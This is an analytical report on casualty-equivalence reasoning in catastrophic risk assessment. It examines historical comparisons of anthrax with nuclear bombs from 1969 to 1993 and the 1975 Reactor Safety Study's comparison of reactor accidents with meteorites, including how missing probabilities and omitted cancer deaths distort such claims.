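# Casualty-equivalence reasoning in assessing catastrophic technology risk

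## What it means to express a threat as a number of deaths

Casualty equivalence is the claim that two different threats are alike because they would kill or injure a similar number of people. Analysts, officials and journalists make such claims to compare an unfamiliar threat to something people already fear, such as a nuclear bomb, a past pandemic or an earthquake. The practice began with weapons and nuclear reactors and has since spread to drones, fentanyl and artificial intelligence.

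A well-known example concerns anthrax, a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them. *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*, a fact sheet from the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, states that 250 pounds of spores released over Washington "could cause more deaths than a 1-megaton hydrogen bomb". The claim appears to come from *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave an estimate of 130,000 to 3 million deaths from anthrax. To judge the comparison, a reader would need to know the weather, how densely people live under the cloud, whether anyone warns or treats them, and where the bomb goes off. The reader would also want to know how likely each event is. Wilson's *Biological Terrorism*, an article in the magazine *The Scientist*, repeated the comparison but added that the probability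 of such attacks "remains debatable".

### Deaths, casualties and averages

A casualty is a person killed or injured, so a bus crash that kills 3 people and injures 27 causes 30 casualties. The Department of Defense uses the term more broadly, and its casualty procedures also cover missing and ill personnel. People often write "casualties" when they mean deaths, which can cause large errors. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the Hiroshima bombing killed about 68,000 people and injured another 76,000, for a total of 144,000 casualties. Other estimates put the deaths alone at around 140,000. A figure of "about 140,000" for Hiroshima could therefore mean either all casualties or only deaths.

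A scenario death toll is the number of people who would die if one described event happened. Suppose engineers conclude that if an old dam collapsed suddenly at night, 400 people in the town below would die. The scenario death toll is 400 whether the dam is sound or crumbling.

Expected deaths per year take likelihood into account. The analyst multiplies the yearly probability of each possible event by its death toll and adds the results. If the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the collapse that kills 400 people and a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller breach that kills 5, these contribute 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5 expected deaths per year. This figure is a long-run average, so a thousand such dams would cause about 500 deaths a year in total, with no deaths at nearly all of them.

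The value of a statistical life is the sum a government uses to convert one expected death avoided into money. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) bases it on what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. If each of a town's 10,000 residents would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life there is $10 million. Economists mostly estimate the real figure from how much more employers must pay for riskier jobs. The department's figure is now $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the web page for its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. At that rate, a repair that cut the dam's expected deaths from 0.5 to 0.1 a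 year would be worth about $5.7 million a year.

The name is misleading because, as the department's economists stress, the sum is the price of a reduction in risk, not of anybody's life. They also assume that a person will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, and they warn that this fails once the payment becomes a substantial part of someone's income. The warning hardly matters for car crashes, but it can matter a great deal for global catastrophes. If a forecaster puts a 5 percent chance on an event that would kill everyone, each person's own risk is 5 percent, and the formula implies that an ordinary resident of the imaginary town would pay $500,000 to remove it, which is more than most of them have.

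### Four choices behind every equivalence

Anyone who expresses a threat as a number of deaths has chosen what counts as harm, over what time, in which scenario, and with what probability, even if they didn't write those choices down.

A death count leaves out injuries and property damage. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that a 1-megaton bomb over Detroit might kill 470,000 people and injure 630,000 more, so total casualties would be more than twice the number of deaths. The ratio of injured to dead differs from one kind of threat to another, so two threats with equal death tolls can have very different casualty totals. The same agency pointed out that nuclear weapons, unlike chemical and biological ones, also destroy property on a massive scale. A comparison of death tolls does not distinguish a city with its buildings standing from a city in rubble.

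Even a count of deaths depends on whose deaths are included. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, a historian's review of seventy-five years of estimates, found that published figures for Hiroshima cluster around two numbers, about 70,000 and about 140,000. American government studies produced the lower figure in the 1940s and depended heavily on guesses about how many people were in the city that day. Stafford Warren, who led the first American effort, told Congress that he could not offer figures that were "more than a guess". The higher figure comes from Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s, who added groups that earlier statistics had missed, including Korean forced laborers and commuters. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two numbers, and advises anyone who uses one of them to say who produced it.

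A death toll also depends on the period it covers. According to Wellerstein, almost all the Hiroshima estimates cover people who died within several months of the bombing. They therefore leave out later deaths from leukemia and other cancers caused by radiation, which can take years to appear. Including those deaths may change a bomb's toll only modestly, but most of the predicted deaths from a reactor accident may be from cancers decades later, so the choice of period can determine the estimate. A comparison that counts deaths over four months for one event and over two years for another, such as an epidemic, is misleading, and the error is easy to miss.

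The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that the scenario behind its comparison of weapons rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", which it considered good enough for ranking the weapon types against one another. The death toll of a familiar threat also depends on assumptions, though readers tend to notice only those made about the new one. In one part of the agency's volume, a 1-megaton bomb kills 470,000 people in Detroit. In another part, which assumes 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometer, the same size of bomb kills between 570,000 and 1.9 million. The figure for the familiar event can also be wrong. To explain what "mass destruction" means, the agency compared Hiroshima with the Allied bombing of Dresden, which it said killed between 130,000 and 200,000 people. A commission of historians appointed by the city of Dresden concluded in 2010 that the raids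 killed 25,000 at most. Anyone who had relied on the agency's figure to describe a new weapon as "another Dresden" would have been off by a factor of five or more, even if their estimate of the weapon's effects was correct.

Probability is the choice people most often skip when they express a threat as a number of deaths. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a possible event, its likelihood, and its consequences. A casualty equivalence usually keeps the event and its consequences and drops the likelihood. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise requires both probability and consequences in a quantitative analysis, unlike qualitative assessments, which describe a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk. By her standard, "as deadly as a hydrogen bomb" is not yet a quantitative statement of risk, even though it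 is based on a number.

### Two threats with the same death toll

An invented example shows how much the missing probability can matter. A coastal city faces a flood that would overtop its sea wall and a toxic cloud from a chemical depot. Either would kill 10,000 people. In any year, the flood has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and the toxic cloud a 1 in 10,000 chance. The table also includes the city's road crashes, which kill one person at a time, and values all three risks at $14.2 million per expected death.

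| Invented threat | Deaths per event | How often | Expected deaths per year | Value of removing it, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 10,000 | 1 in 100 each year | 100 | $1.42 billion |
| Toxic cloud | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 each year | 1 | $14.2 million |
| Road crashes | 1 | 100 each year | 100 | $1.42 billion |

The depot could kill as many people as the flood, but one of the two threats is a hundred times worse on average. A mayor who split the safety budget equally between them because they could kill the same number of people would ignore that difference.

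Nobody really knows the probability of an accident that has never happened, but a rough estimate can still be useful. Suppose the engineers can only say that the chance of the toxic cloud is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Its expected deaths are then between 10 and 0.1 a year, and the flood still ranks higher across the whole range. The ranking fails only if the engineers are wrong by a factor of a hundred. Errors that large are entirely possible for some of the threats in the later cases, and it may be impossible to rank those threats.

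Averages also hide how deaths are spread over time. The flood and the road crashes each have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, but the city's hospitals cope with the crashes every week and would be overwhelmed on the night of the flood. Emergency bed planners need the scenario death toll, and the expected figure is of little use to them. Engineers use frequency curves, which plot how often events of each size occur, to show both. Neither the scenario toll nor the expected toll reflects whether a disaster makes another more likely, can be traced to whoever caused it, or might start a war.

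### Why analysts count anyway

Governments have limited money and many dangers to spend it on, so they must set priorities. Kaplan and Garrick argued that because nobody can avoid all risk and people can only choose which risks to run, rational decisions need a clear, quantitative way to express risk. Presidential orders require the Department of Transportation to evaluate the costs and benefits of its regulations and investments in monetary terms, so it needs a dollar value for each death avoided. Death counts also help explain threats to the public, since a one-line comparison with a hydrogen bomb conveys what a page on aerosol physics would not. Finally, a statute that applies only to "catastrophic" risks needs a threshold for catastrophe, and a number of deaths is an easy one to set.

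The strongest argument for expressing a threat as a number of deaths is that readers can check a number if its assumptions are stated, which they can't do with an adjective. The American estimates of deaths at Hiroshima depended on particular figures for the city's population, so later scientists could identify the people those figures had missed and revise the count. The value of a statistical life can be checked in the same way. For its 2013 revision, the Department of Transportation listed fifteen wage studies, excluded two because their estimates (about $22 million and $36 million in 2012 dollars) looked implausibly high, excluded four more for other stated reasons, and averaged the remaining nine. An economist who thinks the department was wrong to exclude the high estimates can put them back and recalculate the average.

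Declining to count deaths also has consequences. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution, and would consider only the costs to industry. The illnesses and deaths still occur under the new method, but they have no weight in the economic comparison, which comes close to valuing them at zero. The change also shows that converting deaths to dollars is a policy decision that an administration can reverse.

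But the argument for numbers holds only if the assumptions are stated with the figure, and very often they aren't. The Office of Technology Assessment published a range and a caveat, but the Heritage Foundation's readers got one sentence with neither. Wellerstein noticed that low Hiroshima figures tend to appear in writing that stresses the need for the bombing, and high ones in writing that stresses the victims' suffering. In a longer article, excerpted on the history website Bunk, he wrote that numbers stripped of their technical context serve mainly as "a form of moral calculus". The people such a figure is meant to persuade can't check it, so it loses its one clear advantage over an adjective.

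Whether to trust a figure therefore has to be decided case by case. For each of the eight cases that follow, from anthrax to AI, this report covers how the figure was produced, whether it held up, and what a government or company used it to decide.

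## Anthrax compared with nuclear bombs, 1969 to 1993

The Heritage Foundation's comparison of anthrax with a hydrogen bomb appears to rest on a calculation in an August 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995. The office estimated a lethal area for each weapon, then multiplied that area by an assumed density of 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometer.

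### Lethal area times population

A weapon's lethal area is drawn so that about as many people would survive inside it as would die outside it. The agency could therefore count everyone inside as dead and everyone outside as alive. It took the lethal areas for anthrax and sarin, a nerve agent, from a computer model. For nuclear bombs it used the zone where blast pressure reaches 5 pounds per square inch, enough to level wooden houses. It assumed the bombs would explode in the air and produce little deadly fallout.

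A 12.5-kiloton atomic bomb, the size the agency gave for Hiroshima, has a lethal area of 7.8 square kilometers. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.) At 3,000 people per square kilometer, that gives 23,400 deaths, and at 10,000 it gives 78,000. The agency rounded these to 23,000 and 80,000.

| Weapon | Lethal area (sq km) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5-kiloton atomic bomb | 7.8 | 23,000 to 80,000 |
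| 1-megaton hydrogen bomb | 190 | 570,000 to 1.9 million |
| 100 kg of anthrax, least deadly weather | about 45 | 130,000 to 460,000 |
| 100 kg of anthrax, middle case | 140 | 420,000 to 1.4 million |
| 100 kg of anthrax, deadliest weather | about 300 | 1 million to 3 million |
| 1,000 kg of sarin, middle case | 0.8 | 400 to 800 |

The two areas marked "about" come from dividing the agency's deaths by its population densities.

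In most rows, the highest death estimate is about three times the lowest because the assumed population density varies. But both weapons fall on the same imaginary city, so density cancels out and the comparison depends only on the area affected. Anthrax affects a larger area than the hydrogen bomb in the deadliest weather, about 300 square kilometers against 190, and a smaller area in the other two cases. The usual summary, "130,000 to 3 million deaths", hides this because it runs from a sparsely populated city in weather that hampers the attacker to a crowded one in weather that helps.

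If each kind of weather is equally likely, anthrax kills roughly 520,000 people on average in the less crowded city, compared with 570,000 for the hydrogen bomb. The bomb is therefore a fair comparison on the agency's own assumptions. The doubtful assumptions, which all three anthrax rows share, are that the attackers release the material very efficiently and that nobody in the city has any protection.

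### Earlier estimates

The United Nations report *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), written by fourteen experts appointed by Secretary-General U Thant, compared what a single bomber could do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It estimated that a 1-megaton nuclear bomb would affect up to 300 square kilometers and kill 90 percent of the people there. Fifteen tons of nerve agent would affect up to 60 square kilometers and kill half. Ten tons of a biological agent would affect up to 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, where half the people would fall ill and a quarter would die without treatment.

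Those areas cannot be converted into deaths as the later American ones can, because no city covers anywhere near 100,000 square kilometers. At 3,000 people per square kilometer, an area that size would hold 300 million people, and 75 million would die. The experts also conceded, much later in their text, that the area receiving an effective dose might be far smaller.

The 1969 UN report called such comparisons "at best, hypothetical exercises" and, in a later chapter, "hazardous and often futile". Yet it introduced its own table with the words "The figures speak for themselves." U Thant's foreword repeated his 1968 statement that nuclear weapons were "several orders of magnitude" more destructive than chemical and biological ones. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which the biological weapon affects 300 times the area that the nuclear weapon does.

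The 1969 inquiry is also the supposed origin of a famous set of cost estimates. Wilson quotes a 1987 book by Douglass and Livingstone, which says experts told a UN panel in 1969 that causing civilian casualties might cost about $2,000 per square kilometer with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. These estimates appear neither in the United Nations table nor in its chapter on economics. Perhaps a witness offered them and the panel left them out. The table does list what a country would have to invest over several years to acquire each capability: $5 billion to $10 billion for nuclear weapons, and $1 billion to $5 billion each for chemical and biological ones. Dividing these sums by the areas gives at least $17 million per square kilometer for nuclear weapons and at least $10,000 for biological ones. The results are not very meaningful,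 because the money buys a whole weapons program, but the biological figure is still far above $1.

The experts themselves concluded that chemical and biological weapons are "not a cheap substitute" for other weapons. Newspapers reported this correctly at the time, for example in *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a New Zealand press story from July 1969 on Papers Past. The $1 figure, which contradicts that conclusion, later became much better known.

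The World Health Organization had supplied material to the UN panel, and in 1970 it published its own study, *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. It estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax released over a city of 5 million would make 250,000 people ill and kill 100,000 of them. That is about 2,000 deaths per kilogram, near the bottom of the range later given by the US Office of Technology Assessment. A 1972 study that Wilson cites put the toll of an anthrax attack on New York at more than 600,000. In 1977 Robert Kupperman, a former chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that biological agents "can rival thermonuclear weapons". People were therefore comparing biological weapons with the hydrogen bomb at least sixteen years before the Office of Technology Assessment published its calculation.

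The closest forerunner came in 1991, after Iraq had fired missiles at Israeli and Saudi cities. Fetter, in *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, asked how many people one missile could kill with different warheads. He assumed a large, sparsely populated city, with about 3,000 people per square kilometer, and estimated the deaths both with and without civil defense:

| Warhead | Deaths without civil defense | Deaths with civil defense |
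|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of high explosive | 5 | 2 |
| 300 kg of sarin | 200 to 3,000 | 20 to 300 |
| 30 kg of anthrax | 20,000 to 80,000 | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Fetter assumed that civil defense halves the deaths from explosives and nuclear bombs but cuts the deaths from chemical and biological weapons by 90 percent. Without civil defense, anthrax and the small nuclear bomb are about equally deadly. With it, the bomb kills between 2.5 and 10 times as many people. The 50 and 90 percent reductions are rough guesses, but they affect the comparison more than the weather does. Applied to the American agency's average case, they reduce the anthrax toll to about 52,000 and the hydrogen bomb's to about 285,000, so anthrax kills less than a fifth as many.

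Fetter's table also points to a probable error in the agency's. The agency gave sarin a lethal area of 0.8 square kilometers in the middle case, which by its own method implies 2,400 to 8,000 deaths. It printed 400 to 800, and the notes to the figure do not explain the difference. For a missile carrying 300 kilograms of sarin, the agency printed 60 to 200 deaths, while Fetter estimated 200 to 3,000, so the agency's death figures are more likely to be wrong than its area. Correcting them does not change the ranking of the weapons in the middle case, but sarin then kills about a tenth as many people as the smaller atomic bomb, rather than the roughly one hundredth that the printed figures suggest.

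The general agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fetter was one of the agency's outside reviewers and both sources assumed the same missile loads of 300 kilograms of sarin and 30 kilograms of anthrax.

### Why explosive energy is a poor guide to deaths

Describing a nuclear bomb in kilotons is already an equivalence, since it compares the bomb to an amount of TNT. Fetter's data show what happens when one estimates deaths by scaling up from ordinary explosives.

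He started with the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London in the Second World War. The 518 V-2s counted there killed 2,754 people and seriously injured 6,523, or 5.3 deaths and 12.6 serious injuries per missile. London had about 35 people per hectare, so each missile had a lethal area of about 0.15 hectares, roughly a fifth of a soccer field. The slower V-1 released similar energy but killed only 2.2 people per missile, mostly because Londoners heard it coming and took cover.

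From the V-2 record Fetter derived a formula for an attack without warning:

deaths = 0.15 × p × Y^(2/3)

Here p is the number of people per hectare and Y is the explosive energy in tons of TNT. The exponent is two-thirds because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, and the area grows with the square of that distance. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore has only 100 times the lethal area.

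For the Hiroshima-size bomb, Y is 12,500. Its cube root is about 23.2, and the square of that is about 540. Multiplying by 0.15 hectares gives 81 hectares, or 0.8 square kilometers. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated 7.8 square kilometers for the same bomb, almost ten times as much.

The formula's estimate is so low mainly because it covers only the effects of a small conventional explosion. A nuclear bomb also burns and irradiates people, and at Hiroshima the fires destroyed about 11 square kilometers of the city. The blast from a large explosion also lasts longer, so it can knock down buildings at pressures they would survive if the blast were brief. The agency's method overestimates deaths from small explosions just as badly. Scaled down to one ton of TNT, its 5-pound pressure zone covers about 1.4 hectares, which implies about 50 deaths per V-2 in London instead of the actual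 5.

So it is possible to get three very different answers for one Hiroshima-size bomb on wartime London:

- Treating it as 12,500 separate V-2s gives about 66,000 deaths.
- Fetter's blast formula gives about 2,800.
- The agency's lethal area gives about 27,000.

The third is the most credible, because Fetter used the actual effects at Hiroshima and Nagasaki to estimate that a slightly larger 20-kiloton bomb has a lethal area of about 10 square kilometers. He also based his much-quoted ratio on these effects: a missile with a Hiroshima-size warhead is roughly 10,000 times deadlier than the same missile with high explosive. His own figures of 40,000 deaths against 5 give a ratio of 8,000, so 10,000 is slightly high. The blast formula would have given a ratio of only about 740 for 20 kilotons.

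### Checking the estimates against real events

Hiroshima is the obvious test of the agency's method. The agency's range of estimates, 23,000 to 80,000 deaths, includes the low count for the city, about 70,000, but not the high count of 140,000. Reaching 140,000 would require about 18,000 people per square kilometer in the lethal area, nearly twice the agency's upper density. Recent writers tend to prefer the higher counts. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, a 2025 review, puts immediate and short-term deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki together at more than 200,000.

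The number of people a nuclear bomb kills depends heavily on the target. Macfarlane's 2005 essay *All Weapons of Mass Destruction Are Not Equal*, on which the next part of this section draws heavily, gives 15 kilotons and 140,000 deaths for Hiroshima, and 21 kilotons and 70,000 deaths for Nagasaki. The larger bomb killed half as many people, partly because hills shielded much of Nagasaki. Even for nuclear weapons, an estimate based on energy and average population density can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The two bombings still provide a rough check on this method, but no comparable check exists for anthrax.

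In 1979, anthrax spores accidentally leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Wilson reports Western estimates of 400 to 1,200 deaths. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had sat on the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel, interviewed families and examined records. In 1994 the team published a list of 66 known deaths. Nearly all of these people had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

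The leak supports the 1993 estimates only by showing that airborne spores can kill people going about their day some distance away. It doesn't support any particular number of deaths per kilogram, because nobody knows how much material escaped. It also shows how unreliable early figures can be. Analysts overestimated the leak's death toll by a factor of between 6 and 18, although counting deaths that have already happened ought to be easier than predicting them.

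The comparison also assumes that attackers can carry out the attack in the model. In the summer of 1993, weeks before the agency published its figures, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill. The sect had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attack fell far short of the lowest figure in the table.

The sect then turned to sarin, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospitals. Hundreds of people sought treatment for every one who died, which shows how poorly a death count can describe a chemical attack. The attack is not a real test of the agency's sarin estimate, because Aum used far less than a tonne and released it underground.

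Aum's failure is evidence about the probability that an anthrax attack succeeds, which the agency's table leaves out. One failure can't establish that probability, and a government weapons program would have far more resources than a sect. If most attempts end as Aum's did, the expected deaths from an attempted anthrax attack are much lower than the scenario death toll.

### Is the range too wide to compare?

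Macfarlane objected that estimates for anthrax vary too much for any comparison. A nuclear bomb in a densely populated area will kill at least tens of thousands of people, she argued, but no such minimum is certain for a biological weapon. She converted several published estimates into deaths per kilogram of anthrax and found that they ranged from 66 deaths to 88 billion. She argued that the models used to produce the estimates depend on limited data and describe worst cases without allowing for a good public health system. She accepted that the upper end "is certainly in the realm" of nuclear weapons, but concluded that there was too little data to put the two in the same policy category.

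The objection is sound, but her range overstates it. Eighty-eight billion is more than ten times the number of people alive, so it can't be an estimate of deaths from an attack and looks like a count of lethal doses. Wilson cites a 1993 claim that a gram of anthrax could in principle kill more than a third of the US population, which works out to about 86 billion deaths per kilogram, and notes that the people who made the claim immediately said such an attack was not feasible. Estimates for an actual city are much closer together. The World Health Organization's figure comes to about 2,000 deaths per kilogram, Fetter's to between 700 and 2,700, and the Office of Technology Assessment's to between 1,300 and 30,000. This spread of about 45 times is still far wider than the hydrogen bomb's, but far smaller than a billion times.

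Defenders of the comparison can reply that planners have to prepare for the upper end. A health department deciding how much medicine to store needs to know how bad an attack could be. Both Fetter and the agency pointed out that an attacker has some choice about when to act, so it would be a mistake to treat the weather as pure chance and plan for the average.

This is a good argument for taking the 3 million figure seriously as a scenario, but a much weaker one for the one-line equivalence. A planner who asks how bad things could be for anthrax should ask the same about the bomb, and the agency's bomb figures already leave out most fallout. The reply also omits how likely the scenario is, and an attacker who can pick the day still has to succeed at everything else. Macfarlane's conclusion seems right for judging a sentence in a speech, though the planners' conclusion seems right for planning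 a stockpile.

### How the conditions fell away

The agency claimed that biological weapons would "in principle" exceed the killing power of nuclear weapons, pound for pound, if delivered efficiently, in the right conditions, against unprotected people. Most of these qualifications were dropped when the claim was repeated.

In 1994 Graham Pearson, the head of Britain's Chemical and Biological Defence Establishment, told a journalist that anthrax "could take out all of Washington DC" and cause up to three million deaths, compared with two million from a hydrogen bomb. He mentioned the weather, but his two figures match the upper ends of the agency's ranges, which assume 10,000 people per square kilometer. Washington had only about 600,000 residents, at well under half that density, so most of the deaths would have had to occur in its suburbs.

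*Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons*, a handout from Brookings, another Washington think tank, reprints the agency's figures but gives only the middle case for anthrax and sarin and does not mention weather. Here the omission worked against the famous line, because a reader would see at most 1.4 million deaths from anthrax and 1.9 million from the hydrogen bomb, and would conclude that the bomb was worse.

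By 2019 the comparison had appeared in a medical journal in a form that is hard to interpret. Azeem, Sharif and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of Preparedness of Health Care Professionals*, surveyed doctors and nurses at a military hospital in Pakistan about their readiness for nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. To explain why the subject mattered, they cited a popular book and wrote that 110 kilograms of anthrax could have effects equivalent to a 1-megaton hydrogen bomb in a densely populated city. In the same sentence they wrote, without giving an amount, that anthrax could be 20 percent more lethal than a 12.5-kiloton bomb, which has one-eightieth the energy of a 1-megaton bomb.

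The hydrogen-bomb version no longer mentioned the weather or the assumption that nobody is protected. It kept only the condition that the city be densely populated, which makes no difference to the comparison because a denser city raises both tolls equally. It also replaced "deaths" with "effects", although anthrax would not destroy buildings. These changes don't undermine the survey of staff confidence, which found that 60 percent of respondents doubted their institution would protect them. But the readers were people who might have to treat the victims, and the missing condition about protection was the most relevant to them.

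Macfarlane argued that treating biological weapons as equivalent to nuclear ones had shaped American policy after 2001, including the government's willingness to threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. She also noted that the US government spent $414 million on civilian biodefense in 2001 and requested about $7.6 billion for 2005, while by her count it was spending less than $2 billion a year on keeping nuclear weapons and materials out of the wrong hands. In 2005 more than 700 scientists signed a letter to the journal *Science* protesting that biodefense was drawing money away from research that mattered more to public health.

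The equivalence does not fully explain this. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001 came between the two budgets, and would probably have raised biodefense spending whatever figures the 1993 table had contained. The gap in spending also does not show by itself that the government got its priorities wrong. Macfarlane stressed that antibiotics, vaccines and protective clothing can greatly reduce the deaths from a biological attack, while almost nothing can be done once a nuclear bomb has gone off. If so, money spent on treatment can save many lives after a biological attack but few after a nuclear one, and the two budgets should differ even if the two weapons would kill the same number of people.

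## Reactor accidents compared with meteorites, 1975

The anthrax tables listed death tolls but no probabilities. American nuclear officials had faced the same gap since 1957, when Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could add only that the probability was "exceedingly low". Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes later attempts to estimate it. One contractor's figures allowed for a major accident as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed failure data with judgment, ran from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission's staff considered both estimates useless.

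In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published his results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its document number. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for only some 200 reactor-years (each equal to one reactor running for one year), and none had melted its core, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown without any past cases from these reactors.

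### From broken parts to accident probabilities

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive material goes on decaying. If nothing carries the heat away, the core melts. The team concluded that only melted fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity.

They traced the ways this could happen with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and works forward. It splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails, and each complete path is one possible accident. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from experience.

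The team illustrated fault trees with the electricity supply to the safety systems, which need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch them on. The alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators. The worked example below uses invented probabilities for the grid, the diesels and the pipe.

| Event | How to get the number | Chance |
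|---|---|---|
| Grid fails when needed | invented | 0.02 |
| Diesel generators fail when needed | invented | 0.05 |
| No alternating current | both must fail, so multiply | 0.001 |
| No direct current | the team's illustrative figure | 0.001 |
| Safety systems have no power | either failure is enough, so add | 0.002 |
| Large cooling pipe breaks | invented | 0.0001 a year |
| Pipe breaks and there is no power | multiply | 0.0000002 a year, or 1 in 5 million |

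The last two rows belong to the event tree, and the others to the fault tree that feeds into it. Adding the two 0.001s very slightly overstates the total because it double-counts the rare case in which both kinds of current fail.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If whatever brings down the grid also wrecks the diesels, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the chance of losing alternating current is 0.02 instead of 0.001, and the whole accident becomes about ten times likelier. Rasmussen's team searched for such links throughout, but in places they had to guess their strength. For an earthquake at the limit of a plant's design, they estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would disable a given safety system. Two independent systems would then both fail 1 time in a million, and two completely dependent systems 1 time in 1,000. The team chose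 a value midway on a logarithmic scale, 3 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 in either direction. This was a sensible way to handle ignorance, but nobody had measured the resulting probability.

Adding the probabilities of all the paths to a core melt gave an estimate of about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. This was uncomfortable because regulators and industry had long assumed a rate nearer one in a million.

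### How to read the frequency curves

Most core melts in the study would kill nobody quickly, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity long enough for it to decay or settle. The study used weather records and census data to estimate deaths for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The worst case required the largest release (less than a tenth of melts), the worst weather (less than a tenth of the time) and wind blowing toward a dense population (less than a hundredth of directions). Multiplied together, these fractions put the worst case at fewer than 1 in 10,000 melts.

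The team plotted the results as frequency curves, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many people on the vertical axis. For example, five hurricanes between 1900 and 1972 each killed more than 400 Americans, so the hurricane curve passes through 5/73, or about 0.07 a year, at 400 deaths. Thirty-two killed 11 or more, which gives 0.44 a year at 11 deaths. A curve always falls toward the right, because every event that kills at least 400 people also kills at least 11.

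The summary gave these frequencies for the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Explosion | once in 16 years | once in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
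| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |

Together, the four human-made causes kill 1,000 or more people about once in 68 years, roughly 15,000 times as often as the reactors. Rounding such ratios, the team claimed more generally that other accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to cause large numbers of deaths.

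The comparison is between two calculated frequencies, since no meteorite on record has killed 1,000 people either. For the meteorite figure, the team took a 1968 worldwide estimate and divided its frequencies by 16, because the United States has about 6 percent of the Earth's land.

The third headline figure was an individual's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident, 1 in 5 billion. The team expected 100 reactors to cause an average of 0.003 early deaths a year and divided that by the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a plant. In the same table, the chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident was 1 in 4,000.

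### The deaths missing from the curves

All three claims cover only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident. The team disclosed this in a footnote to the summary, saying that no data existed on delayed deaths from other kinds of accident, so counting them for reactors alone would be inconsistent. But the rule favors reactors, because it counts nearly all the deaths from a plane crash and leaves out later cancer deaths from a reactor accident.

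The team did calculate those cancers and reported them as deaths per year, at a rate that would last from about 10 to 40 years after an accident. The last column below multiplies the annual rate by 30 to give the total for 100 reactors.

| Chance per year of at least this toll | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year | Cancer deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 170 | about 5,100 |
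| 1 in 100,000 | 110 | 460 | about 13,800 |
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | 860 | about 25,800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3,300 | 1,500 | about 45,000 |

In the first row, the early-death curve shows essentially no deaths, but the team's figures imply about 5,000. The meteorite comparison fails when these deaths are counted. A total of 1,000 cancer deaths is about 33 a year for 30 years. The probability that the reactors cause more than that is over 1 in 10,000 a year, at least 100 times the probability for meteorites. The probability for reactors can't exceed that of a core melt at any of the 100 reactors, which is 1 in 200 a year. Other human-made disasters are therefore 3 to 150 times as likely as reactors to kill 1,000 people, rather than 15,000 times.

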